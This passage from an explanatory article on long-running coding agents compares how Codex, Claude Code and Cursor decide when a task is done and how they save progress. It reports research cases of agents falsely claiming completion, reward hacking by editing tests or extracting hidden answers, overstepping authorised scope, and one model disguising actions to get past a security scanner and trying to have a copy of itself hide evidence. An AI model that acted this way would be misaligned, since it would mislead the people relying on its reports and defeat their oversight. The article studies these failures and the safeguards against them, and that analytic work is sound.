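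Under this arrangement, every worker can finish its task while the project remains incomplete, because no planner created a task for some necessary part. The judge may notice the gap because it considers the whole project. Neither summary includes the judge's instructions or the evidence it used. Cursor's February announcement doesn't mention a judge, so the product customers received may work differently.

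### Migrating 47 components

A team moving the 47 components of a web application from an old programming interface to a new one might give its agent the goal "all 47 components are migrated and all tests pass". Passing tests give the agent little evidence of progress, because the tests probably passed before it started. A better condition also requires that a search for the old interface finds nothing and that no test file has changed.

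In Codex, the agent might spend its first turn finding the 47 components, migrating 12 and running the tests. It ends the turn by reporting that 35 remain. The goal is still active and no message is waiting, so Codex adds the continuation prompt and starts another turn.

After two more turns, the agent has migrated 46 components and the tests pass, but it has overlooked one component that has no tests of its own. If the model relied on the passing tests, it would stop here. In the audit, the model is supposed to find evidence for every requirement, so it should run the search, which finds the remaining component. It migrates that component, repeats the search, reruns the tests, checks that the test files are unchanged, and marks the goal complete. This depends on the model carrying out the audit properly, because it could skip the search and still mark the goal complete.

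In Claude Code, the first turn could go the same way. The evaluator reads that 35 components remain and returns "not yet met" for that reason, so Claude continues. After the third turn, Claude reports that it has migrated all 47 and shows a passing test run. The evaluator can't search the code itself, so under the looser condition it could easily accept Claude's count and the genuine test result. The better condition requires a search result, which the transcript lacks, so the evaluator has a clear reason to answer "not yet met". Claude then runs the search, which shows the component that was left.

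Now suppose that the last component depends on a charting library that doesn't support the new interface. Codex's model has to encounter this obstacle in three consecutive turns before it may mark the goal blocked. Claude Code's evaluator can return "impossible" after a single turn, since Anthropic lists no minimum. Codex may therefore use more tokens before it gives up, but Claude Code could end the job too early, when another attempt might have solved the problem, perhaps by replacing the library.

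A Stop hook could run the search and the tests itself, then return exit code 2 with the names of any components left over. It wouldn't depend on Claude to print the right evidence. But if the team put the hook in the project's shared settings, it would also hold up a colleague until the whole migration was finished, even if they had opened a session just to fix a spelling mistake.

### What each kind of judge can detect

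These products use four kinds of judge, often in combination.

| Judge | Examples | Can detect | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The working model | Codex goals | Any gap that it looks for, using all its tools | Mistakes that come from its own reading of the task |
| A second model | Claude Code's evaluator, the judge in Cursor's experiment | Claims that conflict with the condition or the evidence | Anything outside the material it can see |
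| An automated test | A script in a Stop hook | Exactly what its author wrote it to check | Requirements that nobody turned into a test |
| A person | Plan approval and code review | Results that meet the request but not the need | Small faults in a very large change |

The working model has the most information. It has seen the files, the failed attempts and the test results, and it can run another check at any time. But its audit of its own work may repeat its earlier mistakes. If the model took "components" to exclude those in one subfolder, it will probably leave them out of its checklist too, so the audit will pass without checking them.

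A second model reads the condition without that history of decisions, so it may notice that the subfolder was left out, but only if the transcript shows that the subfolder exists. Changes to a page's appearance are harder for Claude Code's evaluator to judge, because the transcript may contain no evidence that the layout is correct. claudekit warns that the loop can drift indefinitely on such work and recommends a strict cap on turns. A second model that can open files or view the page avoids this problem, but it costs more and takes longer.

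Automated tests are the most consistent way to check whether a task is finished. They check the result itself, so a confident summary isn't enough to pass, and they usually give the same verdict on the same code. Flaky tests, which pass or fail at random, are an exception, and OpenAI advises users to state in the goal how the agent should treat a benchmark that may be flaky. Code can also pass a test without properly solving the problem, and an agent that is free to edit the tests can change what they measure.

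Only a person can recognise that the request left something out. Cursor reports that, in its own work, a long-running agent wrote a ten-thousand-line change to control how isolated programs use the network. A large test suite found very few issues. The follow-up work was mainly changes that Cursor hadn't specified in its original request, so no judge working from that request could have asked for them.

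People are also the slowest judges, and they may be asleep when the agent finishes. One Cursor customer described starting a 52-hour task and coming back to a proposed change of 151,000 lines. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 302 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read it all. In practice, they would have to read selected parts and rely on tests for the rest.

A script and a human reviewer are more useful together because they miss different problems. In a component migration, for example, a script can count the components and run the tests after every turn with little overhead, which keeps the agent from finishing too early. A person can then look at the finished pages once and decide whether the result is what the team wanted.

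### When the goal is to improve the code

Instructions such as "Make the website faster" and "Improve the code" set no threshold that a judge could check. The first useful edit satisfies "Improve the code" if it means making the code better than before, but the agent may never satisfy it if it means making the code as good as possible.

Codex would still run its audit, but the model would have to invent the requirements. It might remove some duplicated functions, decide that the goal was to reduce duplication, and mark the goal complete after one turn. If it decided instead that every name in the program should be clear, it could continue until its budget ran out. The instruction not to shrink the objective wouldn't help much, because the objective never had a definite scope.

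Claude Code's evaluator would face the same problem. If it read that Claude had simplified one module, it could reasonably decide either way on whether the code had improved. If it answered "not yet met", its reason would become guidance for the next turn, so the evaluator would in effect be choosing work that the user never asked for. Daily Dose of Data Science's *Claude Code's /goal Command*, a newsletter article, warns that vague conditions lead either to loops that use tokens without progress or to evaluators that "hallucinate" success. The warning fits how the command works, but the article gives no figures on how often either happens.

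OpenAI suggests describing the work in ordinary language, asking Codex to draft a goal, and then tightening the draft before activating it. "Improve the code" might become a goal that no file is longer than 500 lines, all tests pass and the public interface stays the same. Anthropic lists a similar job, splitting a large file until each part is under a size limit, as a good use of /goal. Either product can check such a condition, but the user has replaced "better" with "shorter files", and a program made of short files can still be hard to understand.

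A backlog needs a clear end state to work as a goal. OpenAI says that a goal should be smaller than an open-ended backlog, while Anthropic's examples include working through a labelled backlog until the queue is empty. Both can be right, because an agent can finish a fixed list of 30 bugs. But if colleagues add new bugs faster than the agent can fix them, the queue may never be empty, and the goal becomes an ongoing assignment.

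Some open-ended work has no natural threshold, but the user can still define what the agent must deliver. OpenAI describes asking Codex to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a paper by Buehler, Gonon, Teichmann and Wood on using neural networks to manage financial risk. "Reproduce the paper" would have been too vague a goal, so OpenAI recommends asking Codex to attempt every headline result and finish with a report separating what it reproduced, what it only approximated, what it couldn't do and what remained uncertain.

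Codex rebuilt the pricing and hedging calculations and trained new models for several of the experiments. It couldn't reproduce the original experiments exactly because the paper doesn't supply the random seeds, training data paths or saved models. A goal of exact reproduction would have been impossible to meet, but the goal was a report, so Codex could finish and disclose the gaps. OpenAI calls the result a partial and approximate reproduction. This is OpenAI's own product demonstration, and its guide doesn't mention an outside check of the report.

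## How completion checks fail

Any of these judges can be wrong. An agent may stop before the work is complete, pass the check without doing the task, or continue after the useful work is done. A remedy for one failure can make another worse. For example, a rule that keeps an agent working longer also gives it more chances to do something nobody wanted.

### Stopping too early

Agents often stop early because they check their work against their own idea of the task. If an agent misreads a specification and then writes tests based on the same misreading, the tests pass and it has no reason to continue.

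In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) measured how often agents wrongly report success on long jobs. They gave nine models 69 software projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests, such as moving a programming-language interpreter to its next version. Each request had a budget of two to four hours and started from the code the agent had left after the previous one. Hidden tests graded the result, and the agent had to pass every check to get credit. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the requests but completed the whole chain in 18.5% of its attempts.

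Few of the failures came from a lack of time, since only 12% of failed requests ran to within five minutes of the limit. Zeng and colleagues also labelled a sample of 2,157 final reports to see why the agents stopped. In 52% of failed requests, the agent reported that the work was complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. In another 26%, it listed specific problems and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

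A claim of completion was therefore weak evidence of success. Agents made an unqualified claim on 73% of the requests they passed and 52% of those they failed, and they failed 65% of requests overall. The chance that a request had failed, given such a claim, was

(0.65 × 0.52) / (0.65 × 0.52 + 0.35 × 0.73) = 0.57.

A reader who saw the claim could lower their estimate of the chance of failure only from 65% to 57%. Claims by Claude Opus 5.5 were more informative, with a failure rate of 26% after a claim and 43% overall. For Grok 4.7, the rates were 82% and 86%. Some of the false claims may have been nearly true, because one wrong result among hundreds of tests was enough to fail a request.

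In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 built a page-layout engine that passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. Two public tests covered that feature, compared with 22 hidden tests. Agents that passed where others failed had mostly compared their work with something independent, such as an official test suite or the original program. Some of the failing agents had seen the fault and explained it away. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got a result that contradicted the documentation, accepted it because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

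Developers also encounter false claims in ordinary use. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions. In one of them, a developer asked the agent to re-verify a task item by item. The agent responded with a more detailed claim, saying that all ten items were complete and the feature worked, but the developer's next message was an error about a missing database column.

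Researchers don't always define an early stop well. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a test of building whole code repositories, reports that the model Qwen3-Thinking stopped early in 49.0% of 104 tasks. But it counts every run in which the agent declares the task finished in fewer than 100 turns, which would include an agent that did the job quickly. A separate category covers agents that never declare the task finished, for instance because they stop to ask a question when nobody is there to answer.

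OpenAI addresses early stopping with an audit that Codex carries out under /goal, and Anthropic does so with a separate evaluator in Claude Code. Either should help when the agent lists the remaining problems and stops anyway, because the transcript already shows that the work is incomplete. They have less evidence when the agent trusts its own tests, so it helps to name an independent check in the goal, such as an official test suite. Researchers could test either remedy directly by giving agents the same requests with and without /goal and comparing how many failed requests the agents report as complete.

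### Passing the check without doing the task

A test is only a proxy for what the user wants. An agent may be able to pass without doing the work by editing the tests, finding the expected answers, or writing code that recognises the test inputs. Researchers call this reward hacking, after the reward a model receives in training when it passes a check.

Cheating is easiest to identify on tasks with no honest solution. *Truthgate* (2026), a paper on detecting cheating by coding agents, summarises ImpossibleBench, an earlier benchmark of coding tasks altered so that no legitimate program could pass the tests. Any pass therefore shows that the model cheated. Frontier models often passed, for example by changing the tests or writing special cases for them. Models may cheat less on ordinary tasks, where honest work can succeed.

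On solvable tasks, researchers have to separate cheating from honest mistakes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. It defined the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

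Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their pass rates on visible and hidden tests grew with program size. The gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.21). On programs of more than 25,000 lines, the worst gap was 100 points, where the agent passed every visible test and no hidden one. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was a table of memorised test inputs.

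Zhao and colleagues go too far in attributing the whole gap to reward hacking. An agent that honestly builds two database features but can't make them work together produces the same kind of gap as one that cheats. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if the cause were a lack of skill. Whatever its cause, the gap is useful to anyone relying on visible tests because it measures how much those tests overstate the program's quality.

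Telling the two causes apart requires evidence about the agent's conduct. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect reward hacking: hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a language model acting as judge. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added little. Codex and Claude Code both engaged in explicit reward hacking, in an environment the researchers had deliberately made easy to exploit.

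Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a model judge on longer work in *SWE-Marathon*. They ran 13 combinations of agent and model five times on each of 20 tasks, with time limits of two to ten hours, for 1,300 runs in all. The judge read the full record of each run and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 marked the first action that looked like an exploit, and 0.85 or more meant that the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. The researchers report reward-hacking behaviour in 13.8% of runs, or about 179, counting both attempts and successes. Every combination solved fewer than 30% of its tasks.

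Benchmark designers can make cheating harder. Zeng and colleagues rebuilt each program from its source code before grading, kept the expected answers where the agent's code couldn't read them, and attacked their own tests to find weaknesses. In one attack, a program stored its earlier answers and appeared to run 194 times faster than the original, compared with 38 times for a legitimate reference solution. The designers blocked this by changing the input on every timed call.

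Most users of a coding agent have weaker defences, because the tests are usually in the same folder as the code the agent is editing. A team could store a clean copy of the tests where the agent can't reach it and have a Stop hook run that copy. Codex's instruction not to accept proxy signals doesn't prevent the model from editing a test.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the task suite it uses to estimate time horizons, and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

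METR calculated the 50% time horizon, which it measures in human working time, in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are discarded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, so these tasks could lie above, at or below it depending on how cheating is counted.

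METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for work it didn't do and produces an estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR also believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get a different rate from the same model.

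METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

### Carrying on after the useful work is over

On shorter tasks, agents often do the useful work quickly and then keep going. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) studied this with five models on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real software issues. They saved the code after every step (one action by the agent and its result) and later ran the official tests on each version. If the first correct version appears at step F and the run ends at step S, the share of the run that comes afterwards is (S − F)/S.

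In successful runs, the median share was between 35% and 60% in the main settings. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its first correct version at a median of step 9, then continued for a median of 10 more steps. Agents spent 48% to 63% of these extra steps on verification, such as running tests, and most of the rest on exploring the code.

Much of this work is reasonable given what the agent knew. Cim and colleagues could identify the first correct version only by running tests that the agent never saw, so an agent that stopped there would have been guessing. The lag is an upper limit on what a perfect stopping rule could save. But in 1% to 8% of runs that reached a correct version, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent kept working, broke it and submitted a wrong one.

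These agents ran too long, while those in the study by Zeng and colleagues stopped too soon. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In most settings Cim and colleagues analysed, the first edit was usually correct in runs that reached a solution, so there was little left to do. The requests in Zeng's study were for whole systems or major revisions, and an agent could easily overlook part of the work. An instruction to "keep checking" might help with a large request but would mostly waste tokens on a small one.

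Agents can also persist when they have no way to succeed. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added obstacles to solvable repair tasks, such as making the source files read-only. They recorded 19,371 runs by eight models, with a limit of 80 steps per run. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, agents had seen enough evidence of this after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued to the limit. Some agents tried to guess passwords or disable tests, and every such attempt the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

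The researchers then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe attempts after sufficient evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The agents could already end a run and report that their work was unverified, so the improvement didn't come just from being able to stop. But the researchers added the tool and the instructions together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

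Results varied widely by model. OpenAI's two GPT-5.6 models never reached the limit even without the handoff tool, while the smaller Qwen3-Coder model used the tool in only 19.7% of the runs that needed it. For Qwen3-Coder, the researchers added a program that checked for signs of an obstacle and reminded the agent to review what it could still do. On a separate set of tasks, this raised the share of blocked runs in which the agent asked for help from 16.3% to 42.5%. The handoff tool also made it easier to quit too early. In ten runs, agents that had it gave up on a temporary fault that would have cleared if they had retried.

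Codex's "blocked" status and Claude Code's "impossible" verdict serve a similar purpose. The experiment suggests that such exits can work, though it tested neither. Codex's three-turn rule should protect against temporary faults, but it also gives the agent more time to try unsafe workarounds.

### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can also finish the task but do more than it was asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to tidy a folder. The agent deletes the junk files, as requested, but also an old file containing the only backup of some production passwords. The agent would pass a check that looked only at whether the junk files were gone.

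Qu and colleagues built 500 such scenarios and ran them about 7,500 times on Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI. Each scenario had two versions, identical except that one included a statement of what the user had authorised. On paired scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. Removing the statement raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model the researchers compared across products.

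The product mattered even more than the wording. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, had rates between 0.2% and 4.5%, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. These rates are useful for comparisons, but they don't show how often agents overstep in daily use, because the researchers chose scenarios that contained a trap.

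Lim and Neo (2026) tried to make the setting more natural in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut 100 real coding sessions off partway through, then had another model play the user and simulate tool results. In one scenario, the user only asked questions, such as why a program was slow. The three models tested edited files anyway in 6 to 31 of the 100 sessions.

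In another scenario, the agent had to change a file that turned out to be read-only. Depending on the model, agents tried to get around the restriction in 87 to 94 sessions out of 100. The agents might have mistaken the restriction for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a project rule that forbade editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then made no attempts in 100 sessions each, though their true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still tried in 13 sessions. In one of these, it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and then reasoned that it needed to work around it.

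A written limit is therefore an easy precaution that often works, but some models will knowingly break it. A completion check doesn't catch this unless it also covers what the agent must leave alone. For the folder, the check would have to confirm that the junk files are gone and that every other file is unchanged.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is the most detailed account of such behaviour from a company. It concerns an internal model that was designed to work autonomously for very long periods and had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored its actions.

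In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. It had been told to post results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent about an hour finding a way past restrictions on outside access, and published its result. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its actions to get past the scanner and told the user so in its comments.

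OpenAI's existing controls judged actions one at a time, and each step could look acceptable even when the sequence led to something the company would not have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, having found that its models got worse at this as runs went on. Finally, it added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

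OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were of low severity, but it gives no counts or false-alarm rate. Some of the misses might still worry the owner of a company's network. In one, the model tried to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason.

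The replay also covered only situations that OpenAI already knew about, and the model didn't necessarily behave the same way each time. Testing new situations with and without the monitor would give stronger evidence. OpenAI says that it saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but it doesn't say how much work the model did in that time. When work is unattended, a pause can also leave the job waiting all night for someone to read the alert.

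### Do these agents have goals that outlast the task?

Cases like these can suggest that an agent has a goal of its own that would outlast the task. Persistence alone doesn't show this, since a Codex agent pursues its goal over many turns because the harness keeps repeating it. A goal that outlasted the task would still influence what the model did after the task had ended and the instructions were gone.

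The published cases don't show this. OpenAI's model published a result for the benchmark it was working on, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated to score better on its current task. Chen and colleagues also mention the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation, not in a product. In each case, the agent used unacceptable means to pursue a goal that came from its current task. Simpler explanations could account for much of what happened.

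The simplest explanation is an ambiguous instruction. OpenAI's model had two conflicting instructions about where to post its result, which explains why it turned to GitHub but not why it spent an hour getting past the restrictions. According to OpenAI, earlier models were less persistent and gave up on that part of the task. The instructions therefore can't explain the difference between the models. The newer model may have been more persistent, more skilled or both.

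Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards completion. If a model earns its reward only when the tests pass, training may teach it to keep trying when it should stop. Models persisted less after the researchers added a handoff tool, which fits this explanation. But the researchers didn't vary the training, so they haven't isolated the cause.

A faulty check could explain the behaviour that METR saw. When a test environment gives credit for extracting a hidden answer, pursuing a good score is enough to lead a model to extract it.

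Concealment is harder to explain. METR reports that in some of the incidents OpenAI shared with it, a model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. A misunderstood instruction wouldn't lead to that, but training that penalises misbehaviour only when someone detects it might, and so might a lasting goal that the model was protecting. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared such overt behaviour, but warned that if later models showed much less of it, they might have learned to evade detection.

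Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | State the limit explicitly | The behaviour stops | Claude Code fell from 17.1% to 0.0% (Qu and colleagues); two of three models stopped (Lim and Neo) |
| Forgotten instruction | Repeat the limit late in a long run | The behaviour falls only in long runs | OpenAI reports better conduct after training the model to remember instructions |
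| Training that rewards persistence | Train similar models with and without a reward for stopping when blocked | The second model persists more | Indirect, from the handoff tool (Chen and colleagues) |
| Faulty check | Repair the check and keep the task the same | The cheating stops | GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in METR's tests, but METR reports no repeat with repaired ones |
| Goal that outlasts the task | End the task, delete its records and assign unrelated work | The agent still pursues the old goal at the expense of the new work | The published cases don't test this |

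More than one explanation can be true of the same case. Kimi K3 still committed 13 violations under an explicit rule, so the rule doesn't remove all the behaviour, but persistence training could cause the remaining violations without any lasting goal.

In the last experiment, an agent that returned to a finished task might only be following its saved notes or an old schedule. The researchers would have to remove those records, confirm that no program was sending the old prompt, and check that the new task gave the agent no reason to resume the old one. Similarly, if an agent carries on after a person tells it to stop, the message may never have reached the model.

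## How progress is saved and what can be undone

A job that lasts many hours produces more text than a model can read at once. If each step takes 30 seconds and adds 1,000 tokens, a context window of 200,000 tokens fills up in 100 minutes, and an eight-hour job would fill it almost five times. To keep the agent going, the harness has to discard part of the history or store it elsewhere. That choice affects what the agent does next and how much of the work a person can later undo.

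### What compaction keeps and loses

When a harness compacts a conversation, a good summary keeps the objective, the state of the work and the next step, and leaves out most of the raw tool output. Anthropic describes this as an irreversible decision, because the harness drops details before anyone knows which ones will be needed. For example, an error message that looked trivial may explain a failure hours later.

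Developers can delay compaction by putting less into the context window. A talk summary from the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) describes two methods. The harness can load the full text of specialised instructions only when a task calls for them, and the model can write a short program that runs a series of tool calls and returns only the final result. Neither method helps with a job that is simply very long.

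Losing an instruction can do more harm than losing a detail. For example, a shop owner might ask an agent to write to 40 customers about a faulty kettle, but not to send anything until she has read the drafts. Three hours later, the harness compacts the conversation into a summary, which records the task, that all 40 drafts are ready, and that the email tool works. The summary is accurate but omits the restriction, so the obvious next step for a model reading it is to send the emails.

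A restriction is probably easier to lose than an objective, because obeying it leaves little trace. The model can tell from the drafts on disk that it is writing to customers, but not that it should wait. Repeated compaction adds to the risk, since each new summary draws on the previous one. If, for illustration, each compaction had a 95% chance of keeping the restriction, the restriction would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving ten.

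Some products let the user influence the summary. In Claude Code, a user can compress only the later part of a conversation, which leaves the original instructions intact, or type a note about what the summary should focus on. But someone has to be at the keyboard to use these controls, and an overnight job may compact its history several times before morning. Codex avoids this problem for the objective by saving it as a goal, and the shop owner could include her restriction there. She could also withhold the email tool until she had read the drafts, which would work even if the model lost the instruction.

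The full history may still exist after compaction. Claude Code keeps the original messages in the session transcript, and Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, lets the harness fetch any stretch of the session log, such as the events just before a particular action. This works well when the summary shows that something is missing, for example by mentioning an error without its details, which the model can then look up. But if the summary omits a restriction altogether, nothing in it prompts the model to search for one.

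### Anthropic's feature list and progress file

A harness can clear the conversation instead of summarising it, then start a fresh agent that reads written notes. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. The new engineer must quickly find out what works, what remains to be done and how to start the program.

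Anthropic's harness prepares for this in the first session, when an "initializer" agent turns the user's request into a set of files and leaves the programming to later sessions. The most important file is a list of features. Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer* reports that the list for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200 entries in JSON, a structured text format, each initially marked as failing.

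That starting value addresses a common mistake. Fode's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* reports that later sessions would see that much of the program already existed and wrongly declare the whole project finished. With the list, a feature counts as unfinished until an agent changes its entry. An agent that finds 140 features passing and 60 failing can see what is left without working it out from the code.

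The initializer also creates a progress file, where agents record their work, and a script, init.sh, that starts the program's servers and runs some basic tests. It sets up Git, a version-control system that stores a project's history as a series of saved changes called commits. Anthropic presents the progress file and the Git history as a pair. Git records exactly which lines changed, and agents can use the progress file to note why they changed them or that an approach has already failed.

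At the start of each later session, a new agent reads these records and runs the script. If the previous session broke the login page, the basic tests may reveal it before the new agent builds anything else. The agent then works on one feature at a time, commits its changes and updates the notes for the next session. In InfoQ (2026), the software practitioner Artem Bredikhin credits this structure, including a script that ensures "every session starts with a working app", with overcoming the loss of memory in a new context window. Frequent commits also limit the damage from a crash. If the agent commits every 20 minutes, a crash loses at most 20 minutes of edits.

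The notes are only as reliable as the agent that writes them. Fode reports that agents often marked features as complete without testing them as a user would, such as when small tests of the code passed but the interface was broken. A false "passing" entry can be worse than no entry, because the agent in the next session has little reason to recheck that feature.

### Later versions of the harness

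Anthropic used fresh sessions partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix the problem, since the agent carried on in the same conversation. Clearing the window fixed it, but each reset used more tokens, took extra time and depended on the quality of the handoff notes.

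*Harness design for long-running application development*, Anthropic's March 2026 follow-up, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the habit. Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. It also added a planning agent that expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, and an evaluator that tested the running program.

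These agents communicated through files. Before each stage, the coding agent proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. The agreement for one stage of a game-making program had 27 criteria. After Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic removed the stages too and had the evaluator check the work once at the end. Anthropic kept the planner because without a planner the coding agent started building straight away and produced a program with fewer features.

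Anthropic compared the full harness with a single agent on the game-making program, using Opus 4.5 for both. The harness cost over 20 times as much, but the tester could play its game, while the single agent's game didn't respond to input. The comparison covers only one build, judged by the engineer who designed the harness. It also can't show how much the saved files contributed, because the harness had a planner and an evaluator too.

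Anthropic tried to find out which parts of the harness mattered. It first stripped the harness down all at once, but the simpler version didn't match the original's results, and it was unclear which of the removed parts had been necessary. The company then began removing one component at a time. That is a better method, but the answer may change with every model, so a team that copied the 2025 design exactly could be paying for resets that its current model doesn't need.

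### OpenAI's plan and status files

OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a similar set of files used in a single run of about 25 hours, in which Codex built a design tool. The files were in Markdown, a simple way to format plain text, and Codex reread them as it worked.

Prompt.md holds the specification, which lists the goals, the things Codex should not attempt, the hard constraints and the checks that define "done". Codex used it to generate Plan.md, which divides the work into milestones small enough to finish in one pass, each with acceptance criteria and test commands. Under a stop-and-fix rule, Codex must repair any failed test before it moves to the next milestone. The plan also records design decisions so that Codex doesn't keep switching between approaches.

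Implement.md contains working instructions, such as keeping each change within the scope of the plan. Documentation.md is the status file, which lists the current milestone, the decisions made so far and the known problems. It helps the agent, and a user who returns after six hours can read it instead of scrolling through a transcript of several hundred tool calls.

| What the agent needs to know | Anthropic's 2025 harness | OpenAI's Codex run |
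|---|---|---|
| What to build | Feature list written by the first session | Prompt.md, written by the user |
| What remains | Entries still marked as failing | Unfinished milestones in Plan.md |
| How to check the work | init.sh and tests of each feature | Test commands for each milestone |
| What has happened | Progress file and Git history | Documentation.md |
| When it reads the files | At the start of every session | Repeatedly during one long run |

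A program can check the feature list more easily. A short script can count the failing entries and restart the agent if any remain, whereas a milestone described in prose usually needs a model or a person to interpret it. OpenAI's files are better suited to restrictions. "Don't send anything before I have read it" fits under hard constraints in Prompt.md, but it doesn't fit in a feature list because it isn't a feature that could start as failing and later pass.

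OpenAI credits the files with preventing drift. This is plausible, since an agent that rereads its instructions from disk can recover them after any number of compactions. But OpenAI describes only one run and doesn't compare it with a run without the files, so the model might have stayed on course anyway.

### Checkpoints in coding agents

Notes help an agent continue but don't reverse its mistakes. To make mistakes reversible, several coding agents save checkpoints that let the user return files to an earlier state.

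Claude Code creates a checkpoint before each prompt from the user. The /rewind command lets the user pick an earlier prompt and restore the code, the conversation or both. Restoring only the code can leave the conversation describing edits that no longer exist, and restoring only the conversation can leave edits in the files with no record of them in the conversation.

This arrangement suits someone who types a prompt every few minutes. A user who types one prompt and leaves for eight hours may come back to a single checkpoint from before the work began, so rewinding would discard the good work along with the bad. Anthropic's documentation doesn't say whether prompts the harness adds automatically, as with /goal, also create checkpoints. Regular Git commits are the safer way to create restore points during an overnight job.

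Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Rewinding after that can fail without restoring any files. Users can set a longer period.

Anthropic offers a similar feature in its Agent SDK, a toolkit for companies that build their own agents. A program built with the SDK can store an identifier for each checkpoint and return to any of them after the session. In Anthropic's example, an agent restructures a file in its first turn and adds tests in its second, and the developer keeps the new structure but undoes the tests. According to WorkBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)*, another coding agent, CodeBuddy Code, offers the same three choices as Claude Code: restoring the conversation, the code or both.

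| Product | What it can restore | Stated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files edited with its own editing tools, and the conversation | Shell commands, most edits by helper agents, linked files |
| Claude Agent SDK | Files changed with the Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools | Shell commands |
| CodeBuddy Code | File changes and the conversation | Shell commands |

All three leave out changes made by shell commands, the instructions an agent types at a command line. This is probably because a shell command can start any program, and the harness can't easily predict which files the program will alter. An editing tool names the file it is about to change, so the harness can copy that file first.

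The gap matters because agents often use the command line to move and delete files. In Qu and colleagues' folder-tidying example, rewinding wouldn't restore the passwords if the agent had deleted them with a shell command.

Long jobs also tend to use helper agents, and Claude Code usually doesn't capture their edits in the main session's checkpoints. Anthropic tells users to reverse those edits with Git. Checkpoints normally leave out edits by the user or another session too, unless the current session has edited the same file. Claude Code skips files that are links to other files and warns the user how many it skipped.

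### Changes outside the files

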